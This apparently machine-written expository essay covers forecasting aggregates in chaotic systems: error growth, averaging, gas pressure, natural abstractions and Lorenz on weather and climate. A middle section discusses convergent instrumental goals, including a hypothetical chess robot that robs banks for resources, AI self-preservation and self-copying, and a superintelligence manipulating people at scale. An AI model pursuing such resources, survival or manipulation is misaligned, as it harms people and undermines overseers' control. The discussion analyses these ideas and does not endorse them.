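# Predictable aggregates in unpredictable systems, and the goals that depend only on them

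## Why details become unpredictable while totals may not

In many systems, it is possible to forecast totals and averages well but not details. Nobody can tell today whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but anyone can say that July there will be warmer than January. Insurers and physicists rely on this difference. It also matters to a newer question about artificial intelligence, which is whether an agent that cannot foresee the details of the world could still reliably achieve its goals if they depend only on totals.

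The Paris forecast is possible because the temperature gap between January and July depends mostly on the height of the sun, which astronomers know centuries ahead, and a monthly mean averages out individual storms. The date of a storm next summer depends instead on the exact state of the atmosphere now. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later treated these as two different kinds of prediction. A monthly mean is an aggregate, meaning a total, average, rate or other summary computed from many details. Crime rates and bank balances are aggregates too. What counts as an aggregate depends on which details you choose. A day's rain is a total over countless drops, but for someone studying the climate of Paris it is a detail, and the ten-year rainfall is the aggregate.

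### How small errors grow

Chaos is deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until forecasts of the details fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains that a given state of a deterministic model always leads to the same later history, and that people who think chaos refutes determinism confuse determinism with predictability.

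Simple arithmetic shows how bad the problem is. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles at every step. After ten steps it has grown 1,024 times, after twenty about a million times, and after forty about a trillion times. A measurement good to one part in a trillion is therefore worthless forty steps later. If engineers now build an instrument a thousand times better, they gain only ten more steps. To get from forty steps to eighty they would need another trillionfold improvement. In general, a forecaster who starts with an error δ and can tolerate an error Δ has

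steps available = log₂(Δ/δ).

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these "logarithmic returns" and use them to argue that chaos would limit even an unboundedly intelligent machine.

Errors in real systems seldom double so evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the growth of a small gap between two histories as gap(t) ≈ gap(0) × e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is an average rate. Doubling at each step corresponds to λ ≈ 0.69. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an error is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It grows by a factor of 32 in total, which averages to a doubling per step.

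A standard example, the logistic map, needs only a pocket calculator. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one ten-thousandth:

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.9213 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9734 | 0.0026 |
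| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |

The gap has grown about a thousandfold in ten steps, close to the 1,024 that steady doubling would give. It cannot keep growing at this rate because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1. Within a few more steps, the first run predicts the second no better than a number picked at random from the map's usual values. The time it takes for a forecast of a system's details to become this poor is called the prediction horizon. For weather, Heninger and Johnson put it at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than a guess from historical records.

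The long-run average of this map is still predictable. From almost any starting value, the average is one half, and a third of the values fall below one quarter. (The exceptions are starting values such as 0.75, which the rule always returns unchanged.) Two people who disagree about the fourth decimal place of the starting value will disagree completely about step 30 but agree about the average over the first million steps.

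### Why averages settle

The law of large numbers accounts for the agreement. Write σ for the standard deviation of one part of a system, which measures how far that part typically strays from its expected value. If N parts vary independently, the high ones and the low ones partly cancel. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total has variance Nσ². Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Hence

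spread of the average = σ/√N.

University of Washington lecture notes give an example in which each draw has a 30 percent chance of success and the class averages 20 draws at a time. The calculated spread of those averages is about 0.1, so most fall between 0.2 and 0.4. With 2,000 draws in each average, the spread would be 0.01.

Totals behave a little differently from averages. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from fifty by about five. In a million tosses, it typically differs from half a million by about five hundred. The gap is a hundred times larger, but it has shrunk from 5 percent of the tosses to 0.05 percent. Whether a total counts as predictable therefore depends on whether one cares about the count or the proportion.

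The logistic map satisfies the formula exactly if the starting value is drawn at random from the map's usual distribution. Each value determines the next, yet successive values have zero correlation. Their standard deviation is about 0.35, so the average of 10,000 values has a standard deviation of about 0.0035. Chaos makes the average easier to forecast here because it quickly erases the influence of the starting value.

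### When the parts move together

Most real parts are not independent. Let every pair have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two always move together. The variance of the average is then

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ².

*Ex. 15.1*, a worked solution to a textbook exercise, derives the variance of an average of N equally correlated variables by counting terms. It adds N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then divides by N². As N grows, the contribution from the variances approaches zero and the contribution from the covariances approaches ρσ².

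The average of a million independent parts has a spread of 0.001σ. If ρ is only 0.01, a correlation that would barely show on a scatter plot, the spread is about 0.1σ, a hundred times larger. Adding more parts hardly helps, since a hundred parts with the same correlation already give about 0.14σ. The effective number of independent parts, meaning the number of independent parts that would give an equally steady average, is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For the million parts this is about 100, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, however many parts are added.

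Averaging helps less when forecast errors are correlated. July days in Paris are all warm, but the forecast already includes that, so it causes no error. An unforeseen heatwave that warms three weeks at once makes the forecast too low for all those days, so the errors don't cancel in the average.

Negative correlation makes the average vary less. The worked solution shows that ρ cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), since a variance cannot be negative. At that limit the average does not vary at all. For example, when card players pass a fixed sum of money around a table, the total stays the same while each player's pile grows and shrinks.

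The same reasoning applies to one quantity measured repeatedly. *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* (2010), a teaching note on averages of dependent data, shows that if correlations fade over a correlation time T, n successive measurements carry about as much information about the average as n/(1 + 2T) independent ones. Its example is the 252 quarterly figures for American economic growth from 1947 to the start of 2010. Their correlation time was just over ten quarters, which left economists with "11 or 12 independent data points to argue over". In the note's limiting case, every value in the series is a copy of the first, so averaging achieves nothing.

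### Four conditions

A forecast of an aggregate can rely on a physical constraint, as with the money on the card table. If it relies on averaging instead, it needs four things.

1. There must be many effectively independent parts. A large head count is not enough, as the million correlated parts show.
2. No single part may dominate. If one part makes up half of the total, its own ups and downs pass into the total at half strength, however many small parts share the rest. Some quantities have heavy tails, with rare giant events that do this again and again.
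3. The underlying rates must stay stable, or change in a way that the forecaster knows.
4. People must not react to the forecast, or to someone's use of it, in a way that changes the aggregate. A traffic service that announces an empty road soon fills it.

Stable rates deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because an average can converge to its expected value and still be useless for forecasting. *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (2022) proves that the average of n terms approaches the average of their expected values whenever the variance of their sum grows more slowly than n². The proof does not require those expected values to stay constant or approach any limit, so the observed average may stay close to its expected value while the expected value itself changes unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson similarly warn that chaos can be non-stationary, so that the statistics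 themselves change unpredictably, or multistable, so that the starting state determines which of several statistical patterns the system falls into. They accept that one can reliably forecast the statistics of simpler chaotic systems.

### Forecasting an aggregate, moving it and wanting it

People discussing what a very capable agent could do in a chaotic world tend to conflate three claims: that someone can forecast an aggregate, that someone can deliberately change it, and that a goal depends only on it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

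Being able to predict an aggregate is different from being able to change it. Everyone can forecast that Paris will be warmer in July, but no one who lives there can change that. A rich investor can push up a small company's share price this afternoon by buying heavily, though no one knows what the price will be in a year. To move an aggregate on purpose, one needs a way to push it and a fair idea of how it will respond, and a record of its past averages provides neither.

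A coarse goal is one whose satisfaction depends only on an aggregate and not on which detailed history produced it. For example, a gardener in Paris who wants to collect 50,000 litres of rainwater from a roof over the next five years has a coarse goal, because any history that yields that total will do, whether the rain comes in a few downpours or months of drizzle. A couple who want a dry afternoon for their wedding on 14 July do not have a coarse goal, although it depends on the same weather. They need one particular afternoon to be dry, and that detail lies far beyond the prediction horizon.

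A coarse goal, one that depends only on an aggregate, can still be hard to achieve. A gardener who wants ten times the rain that the climate delivers can confidently predict failure. The outcome of a coarse goal can also be unpredictable. Someone whose only hope of a large bank balance is a lottery ticket cares only about an aggregate, but that aggregate depends on one draw.

How much chaos would hinder a manipulator depends largely on the manipulator's goal. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, since manipulation is easier for someone who can predict how a person will respond. That seems right for a plan that needs one named official to say yes on a particular day. The argument is much weaker against a plan that needs 3 percent of a million recipients to answer a letter,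 unless the recipients talk to one another, or hear of the plan and turn against it. In either case, the averaging breaks down for the reasons already given.

### Convergent instrumental goals

According to one well-known argument, we can predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its final purpose, because certain intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, would help with a wide range of final goals. These aims are called convergent instrumental goals. Omohundro (2008) gave the first prominent statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) is a robot built only to play chess. More computing power would help it run its algorithms,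 and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both, which motivate it to rob banks even though its purpose looks harmless.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis with five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people have no drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them helps with almost anything else they might want.

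Some of these aims are coarser than others. Money and computing power nearly fit the definition, since the chess robot can use any euro from any source. Survival looks more like the wedding day, because a single event can end it. But Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss software that can copy itself. For such a system, losing one copy matters less, so survival starts to resemble a count of the copies still running. Keeping a goal unchanged is harder to treat as a quantity.

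According to Bostrom, observers could predict that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent aims, but not the specific actions it would take. This leaves open whether the agent could count on reaching those aims in a world whose details it cannot predict, and his qualifications are relevant to that question. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may find them not worth the effort, and one that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. Where rivals exist, he added, strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

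## A gas in a box

A half-litre bottle of air contains about 10²² molecules. Nobody can predict which way a given molecule will be moving a millionth of a second from now. But if the bottle stays sealed and at the same temperature, a cheap gauge will show the same pressure tomorrow as today.

### One molecule's path

At room temperature and normal pressure, a nitrogen molecule moves at nearly 500 metres per second. It travels about 70 nanometres (billionths of a metre) between collisions, roughly 200 times its own width, and collides about seven billion times a second. Suppose a physicist knows the molecule's direction to within a trillionth of a radian, the angle a human hair spans at 70,000 kilometres.

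By the next collision, that error has moved the point of impact slightly sideways. If we treat the molecules as hard balls, the direction of the rebound depends on where the two surfaces meet, so the sideways shift becomes a new error in direction. The new error is roughly the shift divided by the molecule's width, so each collision multiplies the error by about 200. After three collisions, the error is 8 millionths of a radian. After five, which take less than a billionth of a second in total, it is about 18 degrees, and the molecule hits a different molecule from the one the physicist expected.

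Better instruments would hardly help. Even with a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ radians, which is smaller than quantum mechanics allows, a prediction would hold for only about 44 collisions, or six billionths of a second.

### Pressure from impacts

Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that the pressure on a container's walls is the average effect of many molecular impacts, as Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, recount. The calculation is short. A molecule of mass m in a cubic box of side L approaches the right-hand wall at speed vₓ and bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mvₓ. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/vₓ, so it exerts an average force of mvₓ²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mvₓ²/V, where V is the volume of the box. For all the molecules together,

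P = (m/V) × (sum of vₓ² over all molecules).

Collisions between molecules interrupt these trips, but in a thin gas they barely change the result, because any momentum one molecule loses passes to another. If the kinetic energy is divided equally among the three directions, the sum of mvₓ² is two-thirds of the total kinetic energy E, so P = 2E/3V.

In equilibrium, the standard deviation of a molecule's vₓ² is √2 times its mean. But the pressure is proportional to the sum of vₓ² over all N molecules, so by the 1/√N law it typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/N). For 10²² molecules that fraction is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about a millionth of a pascal at normal atmospheric pressure. Raising a barometer by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would change its reading by about the same amount.

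A real gauge responds only to the molecules that hit it. Even so, about 3 × 10²⁰ of them strike a square centimetre in a millisecond, enough to keep the reading steady to within one part in ten billion. Pressure is much less steady in very small volumes. A cube of air ten nanometres across holds about 25 molecules, and its pressure fluctuates by nearly 30 percent.

### What collisions leave alone

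Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another without changing the total, so a gas in an insulated, sealed and rigid box keeps its energy, its number of molecules and its volume. Errors in these quantities do not grow. Someone who misjudges the energy by 1 percent today will still be wrong by 1 percent in a hundred years. An error in a molecule's direction, by contrast, grows 200-fold at the next collision. The temperature of a simple gas follows from the energy per molecule, and its pressure from the energy per unit of volume.

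Conservation alone does not determine the pressure. If every molecule in the box were flying straight left or right, the energy, number and volume would be the same, but the pressure on two of the walls would be three times the usual value and the pressure on the other four would be zero. To get from the energy to the pressure, we also need a reason to expect that the molecules' kinetic energy is split equally among the three directions.

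### Why almost every arrangement looks the same

Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century Austrian physicist, explained why. A microstate is a complete list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules. A macrostate is what a gauge and a thermometer can measure, and a vast number of microstates fit any one macrostate. Boltzmann argued that nearly all the microstates with a given energy, volume and number of molecules look alike at the large scale, an argument physicists now call typicality. Microstates in which all the molecules fly left, or all fly right, exist but make up a negligible share.

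With 100 molecules, the chance that all of them are in the left half of the box at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. With 10²² molecules, it is about 1 in 10 to the power 3 × 10²¹. Boltzmann estimated how long it would take for the concentration of molecules in a sphere of air one centimetre in radius to depart from its average by 1 percent. Baldovin and colleagues give his answer as 10 to the power 10¹⁴ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

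A toy model by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest shows how a system reaches its typical states. The model starts with 10,000 numbered balls in one of two urns. Each move consists of drawing a number at random and moving that ball to the other urn. After 5,000 moves, the first urn holds about 6,840 balls on average, and after 25,000 moves about 5,030. The count then fluctuates around 5,000, typically by about 50. Any move can be undone by drawing the same number again, which is as likely as drawing it the first time, but the count still approaches 5,000 because far more arrangements of the balls give a count near 5,000 than far from it.

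Boltzmann's contemporary Josef Loschmidt objected that if someone reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas would retrace its path to its unusual starting state. Boltzmann accepted this but replied that such microstates are extremely rare. The reversal must also be precise. In simulations that Baldovin and colleagues cite, a small error was enough to stop the gas from returning.

### Chaos or sheer numbers

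Physicists still disagree about how much of this depends on chaos. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2014; not the review with the same title), Chibbaro, Rondoni and Vulpiani report that there is no universal agreement on what makes statistical mechanics valid. One camp, which includes Lev Landau and the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, attributes its validity to the huge number of molecules and considers the details of their motion almost irrelevant.

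Khinchin studied quantities that are sums of one contribution from each molecule, such as pressure and total energy. He proved that for nearly all starting states, the long-run average of such a quantity is close to its average over all states of the same energy. If we take the constants in his theorem to be about one, then for 10²² molecules, at most about three starting states in a million give a long-run average that is off by more than three parts in a million. The true share is surely much smaller, since the proof uses a crude inequality. The proof does not depend on whether the motion is chaotic. Khinchin had to assume that the molecules do not interact, but Mazur and van der Linden later extended the result to short-range forces, except at a few temperatures where the substance may change phase.

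Baldovin and colleagues object to the rival view that chaos makes gases settle down. On that view, a gas settles because a cluster of nearly identical starting states spreads out until nobody can recover the original. They argue that this describes a collection of imagined systems, while anyone can watch a single cup of coffee go cold. They also discuss a map with only two variables that is thoroughly chaotic, yet a recording of it looks the same played backwards.

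Simulations suggest that chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of the review's examples is the Toda lattice, a chain of particles joined by special springs, whose motion is perfectly regular. When researchers put all the energy into a few long waves, it still spread evenly among waves of every length, and the chain's heat capacity matched the standard theory. A chain of coupled rotators moved chaotically at high temperature, but its heat capacity was wrong because each rotator spun almost freely and exchanged little energy with the others. *The role of the number of degrees of freedom and chaos* (Cerino, Cecconi and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports the same irreversible behaviour in chaotic and non-chaotic systems, visible in a single run from almost any starting state far from equilibrium.

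These results favour the large number of molecules, rather than chaos, as the explanation for a steady pressure. Chaos explains why an observer who knows the pressure cannot forecast the motion of individual molecules. Chaos can also steady a long-run average in a system with only one variable, such as the logistic map.

### Jaynes on prediction without details

Two laboratories that put the same amount of gas in the same volume at the same temperature will measure the same pressure, even though the molecules are not in the same places. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded that whatever the experimenters did not control must be irrelevant to any result they can reproduce. To predict such a result, one needs the controlled quantities and a way to handle ignorance about everything else.

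Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the probability distributions that agree with the data, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond the data. He used the example of a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. There are endless ways to load a die to get that average. The maximum-entropy distribution gives a six a probability of about 35 percent and a one about 5 percent, with each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower number. When the known average is the energy of a molecule, the same calculation gives probabilities that fall exponentially with energy, which is Boltzmann's distribution for a gas. Jaynes thought that if the forecast fails, the forecaster learns that some other constraint was at work. In the chain of rotators, that constraint was the energy that each rotator kept.

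Many physicists dislike the idea that a gas's behaviour should follow from someone's ignorance. Baldovin and colleagues quote Nico van Kampen, who held that nobody can verify or falsify a degree of belief and that the starting probabilities must come from the physics. They want a link between the probabilities and the actual motion, and think a result like Khinchin's supplies it. Jaynes considered that link unnecessary. His point about reproducible results holds whichever side is right about probability, but it applies only after someone has reproduced the result, so it cannot show in advance that a new aggregate will be predictable.

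### What a distant observer can use

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that what happens in a gas also happens in most systems. His example is a frictionless billiard table, where chaos soon makes the positions of the balls unpredictable but leaves the total energy as well known as it was at the start. The information about the positions still exists, since the motion is deterministic and reversible, but it has become mixed with decimal places that nobody measured. The only usable information left is a short summary consisting of the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table. Wentworth claims that an abstraction is a summary of this kind, containing whatever information about a system still matters far away.

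"Far away" can mean distant in space as well as in time. When two people talk, the chaotic air between them destroys all information about individual molecules in the speaker's throat, but the larger vibrations reach the listener. Information can also be lost without chaos. If you are told only that two hidden coins match, you learn nothing about the first coin unless you know the second.

An engineer designing a piston needs to know the pressure of the gas. A list of molecular positions would be out of date within a nanosecond. She can double the pressure by halving the volume and letting the gas return to its original temperature, wherever the individual molecules are. Similarly, a driver who wants 2.5 bar in a tyre can reach that goal despite the molecules' chaotic motion, because it depends only on the pressure.

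Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who otherwise criticised Wentworth's work severely, made a similar point about superintelligence. He argued that as a forecaster learns physics, its predictions of a molecule's velocity improve until they match Boltzmann's distribution. After that, more intelligence doesn't improve them until the forecaster can simulate the entire gas exactly.

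Wentworth acknowledged that only observation can show how short the summary of a given system is. If the summary of a gas needed nearly as many numbers as the gas has molecules, it would be useless.

### Objections to Wentworth's argument

Some readers doubted that chaos could account for most human concepts. One pointed out that people call an old document accurate or inaccurate even when the evidence has vanished and the document's accuracy can no longer make any predictable physical difference. Wentworth agreed that physical chaos does not produce every human abstraction, but maintained that the broader idea of information relevant at a distance accounts for them all, once it also covers people's models of the world and of each other's models.

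The same reader observed that the useful description of a hard drive depends on whether you want to store files on it, fit it in a bag or recycle it. Wentworth thinks the world determines which summaries are available. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he described abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world, and elsewhere he compared it to the conservation of energy, which alien physicists would also have to discover. This seems right for a gas, where a person who wants to weigh it and a person who wants to heat it choose from the same short list of quantities. It is less convincing for the hard drive, where the list is long and the choice depends mostly on the user's purpose.

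Another reader noted that living things resist chaos. Cells copy genes accurately for generations, and people lock their doors. Wentworth saw no conflict, since a summary may describe a small part of a system. But these details persist because something maintains them. A bank balance likewise lasts because banks keep records and correct errors, not because a law of physics conserves it.

In 2023, Soares objected mainly to the mathematics. He shared Wentworth's hope that concepts such as "window" might work somewhat like energy, but he found that a central theorem held only for infinitely many variables and did not carry over to large finite numbers, such as the number of windows in the world. A second theorem assumed that a small summary exists, but he wanted to know why small summaries exist. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap, and later said that he had underestimated how hard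 the finite case would be.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) dealt with the first complaint in *Natural Latents*. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a "natural latent" if you can work it out from either part alone and if, once you know it, observing one part doesn't help you predict the other. Temperature roughly satisfies both conditions for two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium. They prove that if one observer's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever variable the other uses to explain the connection between the two parts. They also prove that no other kind of variable guarantees this.

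The theorems hold for finitely many variables and tolerate small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

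Wentworth and Lorell still appeal to chaos to explain why distant portions of a gas are independent once the temperature is known. Their proof needs only the independence, so it would still hold if Khinchin's camp is right about what causes it. Soares's second complaint is harder to answer, because Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist. They expect one where some component of a system stays almost constant while everything else is scrambled, as energy does in an insulated box. We have to measure a less orderly system to find out whether it has such a component.

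## Weather and climate

Sunlight heats the Earth's atmosphere unevenly, and the atmosphere radiates heat to space and exchanges heat and water with the ocean. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that its total energy is fixed, as a physicist can with a sealed, insulated bottle. Edward Lorenz asked what remains predictable in such a system. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), he defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant, and climate as the statistics of all its states over a long but finite span of time.

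The span of time used to define climate has to be finite because statistics over an infinite span could never change, so there would be no climate change to predict. Lorenz saw no single right length. Someone studying ice ages needs millennia, while a farmer cares about decades.

### Two kinds of prediction

A prediction of the first kind, such as "next winter will be colder than normal", follows events in order from a starting state. A prediction of the second kind describes how the statistics would differ if some condition were different, such as twice as much carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. It doesn't predict whether CO2 will double, so on its own it is not a forecast for any particular century.

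Lorenz thought that people who expected CO2 to double would want a prediction of the first kind, which would tell them how the next century will differ from this one, including any changes that would have happened anyway. Without the skill to make one, they might have to settle for the second kind. But the second kind is better for someone who wants to change an aggregate on purpose, because it estimates the effect of the intervention.

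### Why weather forecasts run out

Lorenz set aside the regular cycles, such as the seasons, and asked how fast forecasts of everything else go wrong.

In the first simple models, small errors doubled about every four days. Later global models mostly gave doubling times between two and four days. The growth slows as the errors get larger and stops at the prediction horizon.

Small-scale motion limits how far better instruments can extend weather forecasts. Without it, each halving of the starting error would add another two to four days, indefinitely. Lorenz estimated that errors in features too small for the models to resolve reach full size within a fraction of a day. These features also distort the larger patterns around them. After about a day, the large-scale temperatures are wrong by about one degree and the winds by about one metre per second, even if the forecaster began with the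 large patterns exactly right. Those errors then double every three days, so an error of one degree grows to eight in nine days, or somewhat less because the growth slows. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

Observing ever smaller features would not remove the limit on weather forecasts, because errors in smaller features grow faster. Suppose that errors take one day to spread from patterns 100 kilometres wide to patterns 200 kilometres wide, and that each halving of the width halves the time. Observing patterns down to 50 kilometres then extends the forecast by half a day, and going down to 25 kilometres adds another quarter of a day. However small the patterns observed, these gains never total more than one day. In the logistic map, by contrast, every thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting value allows prediction ten steps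 further ahead.

### Averages lose predictability too

Averaging a year of weather cancels much of the difference between individual storms, but Lorenz pointed out that this does not make the average predictable arbitrarily far ahead. Apart from its regular cycles, the weather never repeats itself exactly, and averaging cannot make a non-repeating series repeat. Forecasts of the first kind, which start from initial conditions, must therefore eventually fail as they extend further ahead, even for averages over a year, ten years or longer.

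Averages over longer periods may be predictable further ahead. Lorenz suggested that annual means might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year means twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He meant these numbers only as illustrations and knew of no theory that gave the real ones.

For such forecasts, how fast small errors grow matters less than how slowly large errors approach their maximum. A model that simulates the first realistically may still get the second wrong, because different physical processes may control them.

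### Slow parts and outside conditions

The ocean changes more slowly than the air above it. If the Pacific is unusually warm today, it will probably still be warm next month. A forecaster can then average the weather that tends to accompany a warm Pacific, and use that average instead of the usual one for the season. This forecast is better than the usual average for as long as the ocean temperature is predictable. Large ice sheets change even more slowly. Lorenz noted that a forecast that the next ice age will not begin within the next century is almost certainly correct.

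A warm ocean's effect on the weather is hard to measure. The difference in average weather between two ocean patterns is far smaller than the variation in weather under either one, so a few years with a warm ocean and a few with a cold ocean may differ mostly by chance.

Conditions outside the system can also determine its statistics. RealClimate (2005), a website run by climate scientists, uses a pot of boiling water as an example. Nobody can tell where the next bubble will rise, but the water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 90°C at an altitude of 2,500 metres, where the air pressure is lower. A cook can predict this change from the altitude without tracking any bubbles.

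### One climate or several

The pot has only one long-run temperature at a given pressure. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has the same long-run statistics whatever state it starts from. The logistic map is transitive for practical purposes, since almost every starting value leads to the same average.

An intransitive system has two or more possible sets of long-run statistics, and its starting state determines which set it keeps forever. Some very simple climate models are intransitive. With the same sunlight, they can settle into either a warm climate or an ice age, because an icy planet reflects enough sunlight to stay cold.

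An almost intransitive system has only one set of statistics in the very long run, but it can behave in one way for a long time and then switch to another. Lorenz found an example in laboratory experiments with a rotating dish of water, heated to imitate the atmosphere. The flow sometimes drifts slowly between patterns, and nothing obvious explains why the drift is slow. He reported a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two such long-lasting states of the real climate.

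Lorenz later argued in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* that the real climate is unlikely to be fully intransitive. Even if perpetual summer would allow two permanent wind patterns, the changing seasons break up whichever is present. After a chaotic winter, the next summer may bring the other pattern.

### Why the two kinds of prediction conflict

Lorenz drew the "perhaps unexpected general conclusion" that the easier it is to predict the climate from its current state, the harder it is to predict how it will respond to changed conditions, such as extra CO2. If the coming decade is predictable because the ocean happens to be warm, that decade is not typical of the long-run climate. A researcher who simulates it with extra CO2 cannot easily separate the effect of the CO2 from the effect of the warm ocean.

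Correlation between years makes an average over them less precise. Suppose that annual temperatures in a simulation typically differ from their long-run mean by 0.2 degrees. If the years were independent, the average of a hundred of them would typically be off by 0.02 degrees. If slow ocean swings give the series a correlation time of ten years, then by the formula for averages of correlated data, those hundred years are equivalent to only about five independent ones, and the average is typically off by 0.09 degrees. The swings help forecasters predict next year's temperature, but they make the error in measuring the effect of a push more than four times as large.

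Longer simulations would solve this, but the large models of the time ran at most about a hundred times faster than the real atmosphere, so simulating a century took at least about a year. Lorenz suggested holding the ocean temperature fixed in the model, unless the CO2 has its effect by changing that temperature. He saw no easy remedy for almost-intransitivity.

### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz discovered chaos in a weather model by accident in 1961. According to RealClimate, he restarted an earlier run from a printout that gave three digits where the computer used six. The new run at first matched the old one and then lost all resemblance to it. Two years later he published a much simpler model of a fluid heated from below, with three changing quantities:

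dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. The other two variables describe how temperature varies horizontally and vertically. Plotted in three dimensions, a run traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, with x mostly positive in one lobe and mostly negative in the other. It circles one lobe a few times, crosses to the other, and crosses back after an irregular number of turns.

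The gap between two nearby runs doubles about every 0.77 time units on average. If they start a millionth apart, they are in unrelated positions after about 18 time units, or some two dozen circuits. After that, nobody can tell which lobe a run will be in at a given moment.

The share of time spent in each lobe is still predictable. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so every run has a mirror image that visits the opposite lobes. Because nearly all starting points lead to the same long-run statistics, runs from those points must spend half their time in each lobe. Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014), part of a blog series on climate physics, plots runs from three very different starting points and shows that all three eventually trace the same shape.

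Adding a small constant to the equations for x and y breaks the mirror symmetry. A run then spends more than half its time in one lobe, though it still crosses between them unpredictably. In *A Nonlinear Dynamical Perspective on Climate Prediction* (1999), the physicist Tim Palmer argued that the real climate would respond to a small push in a similar way, mainly by changing how often it occupies each of its usual patterns. He demonstrates this with a magnet that swings chaotically above several fixed ones. In *State of the Planet* (2023), a Columbia University publication, he explains that if you raise one side of the device with a wedge, the swinging magnet still moves chaotically but comes to favour the lowest fixed magnet.

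A change in the share can take a long time to detect. Suppose the push raises one lobe's share from 50 to 55 percent. An estimate of the share from 400 effectively independent moments in the run has a typical sampling error of 2.5 percentage points, so the shift is only about twice that error. With 25 moments, the typical error would be 10 points, too large to detect the shift reliably.

### Could the climate wander by itself?

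Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt climate forecasts. Science of Doom points out that chaos theory does not establish how long an average must be to stop depending on the starting state. The World Meteorological Organization defines climate by 30-year averages, but perhaps the statistics become stable only over 10,000 years. In that case, a 30-year average could depend on today's conditions just as the weather three weeks from now does. One reader replied that this shows only that 30-year averages might behave like weather.

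*Chaos and the greenhouse warming* recounts Lorenz's warning that 0.6 degrees of warming in a century does not prove that greenhouse gases caused it, since chaos could produce a similar trend. Confidence that they did had to come from the theory of the greenhouse effect.

That theory also provides a reply to the sceptics. Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* states that the physics of radiation "puts the brakes on" changes in global temperature. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space. By the standard radiation law, the Earth should lose about 3.8 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, reduce this to about 1.2 watts. Warming the top 100 metres of the ocean by one degree takes about 420 million joules per square metre. If chaos produced that warming, the extra heat loss would remove nearly two-thirds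 of it in about eleven years.

Chaos might warm the surface by bringing up heat from the deep ocean, but then the ocean as a whole would lose heat, and measurements show that it has gained heat for decades. A chaotic change in cloud cover could warm both the surface and the ocean, but it would have to last for decades and outweigh the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space.

The planet's energy balance is a strong reason to expect long-term averages of global temperature to be predictable, although it takes a decade to correct a deviation, so one 30-year average can still differ somewhat from the next. The argument is much weaker for rainfall in a single region, where no comparable process restores the average, because winds can move rain from one country to another with hardly any effect on the planet's energy budget.

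### New tests of the two-week limit

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the best-known limit on weather forecasts, two weeks, to a 1960s global model in which errors doubled every five days, and argues that longer forecasts are not impossible. Later estimates based on physical models mostly fall between 15 and about 20 days. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports one outlier of about 129 days.

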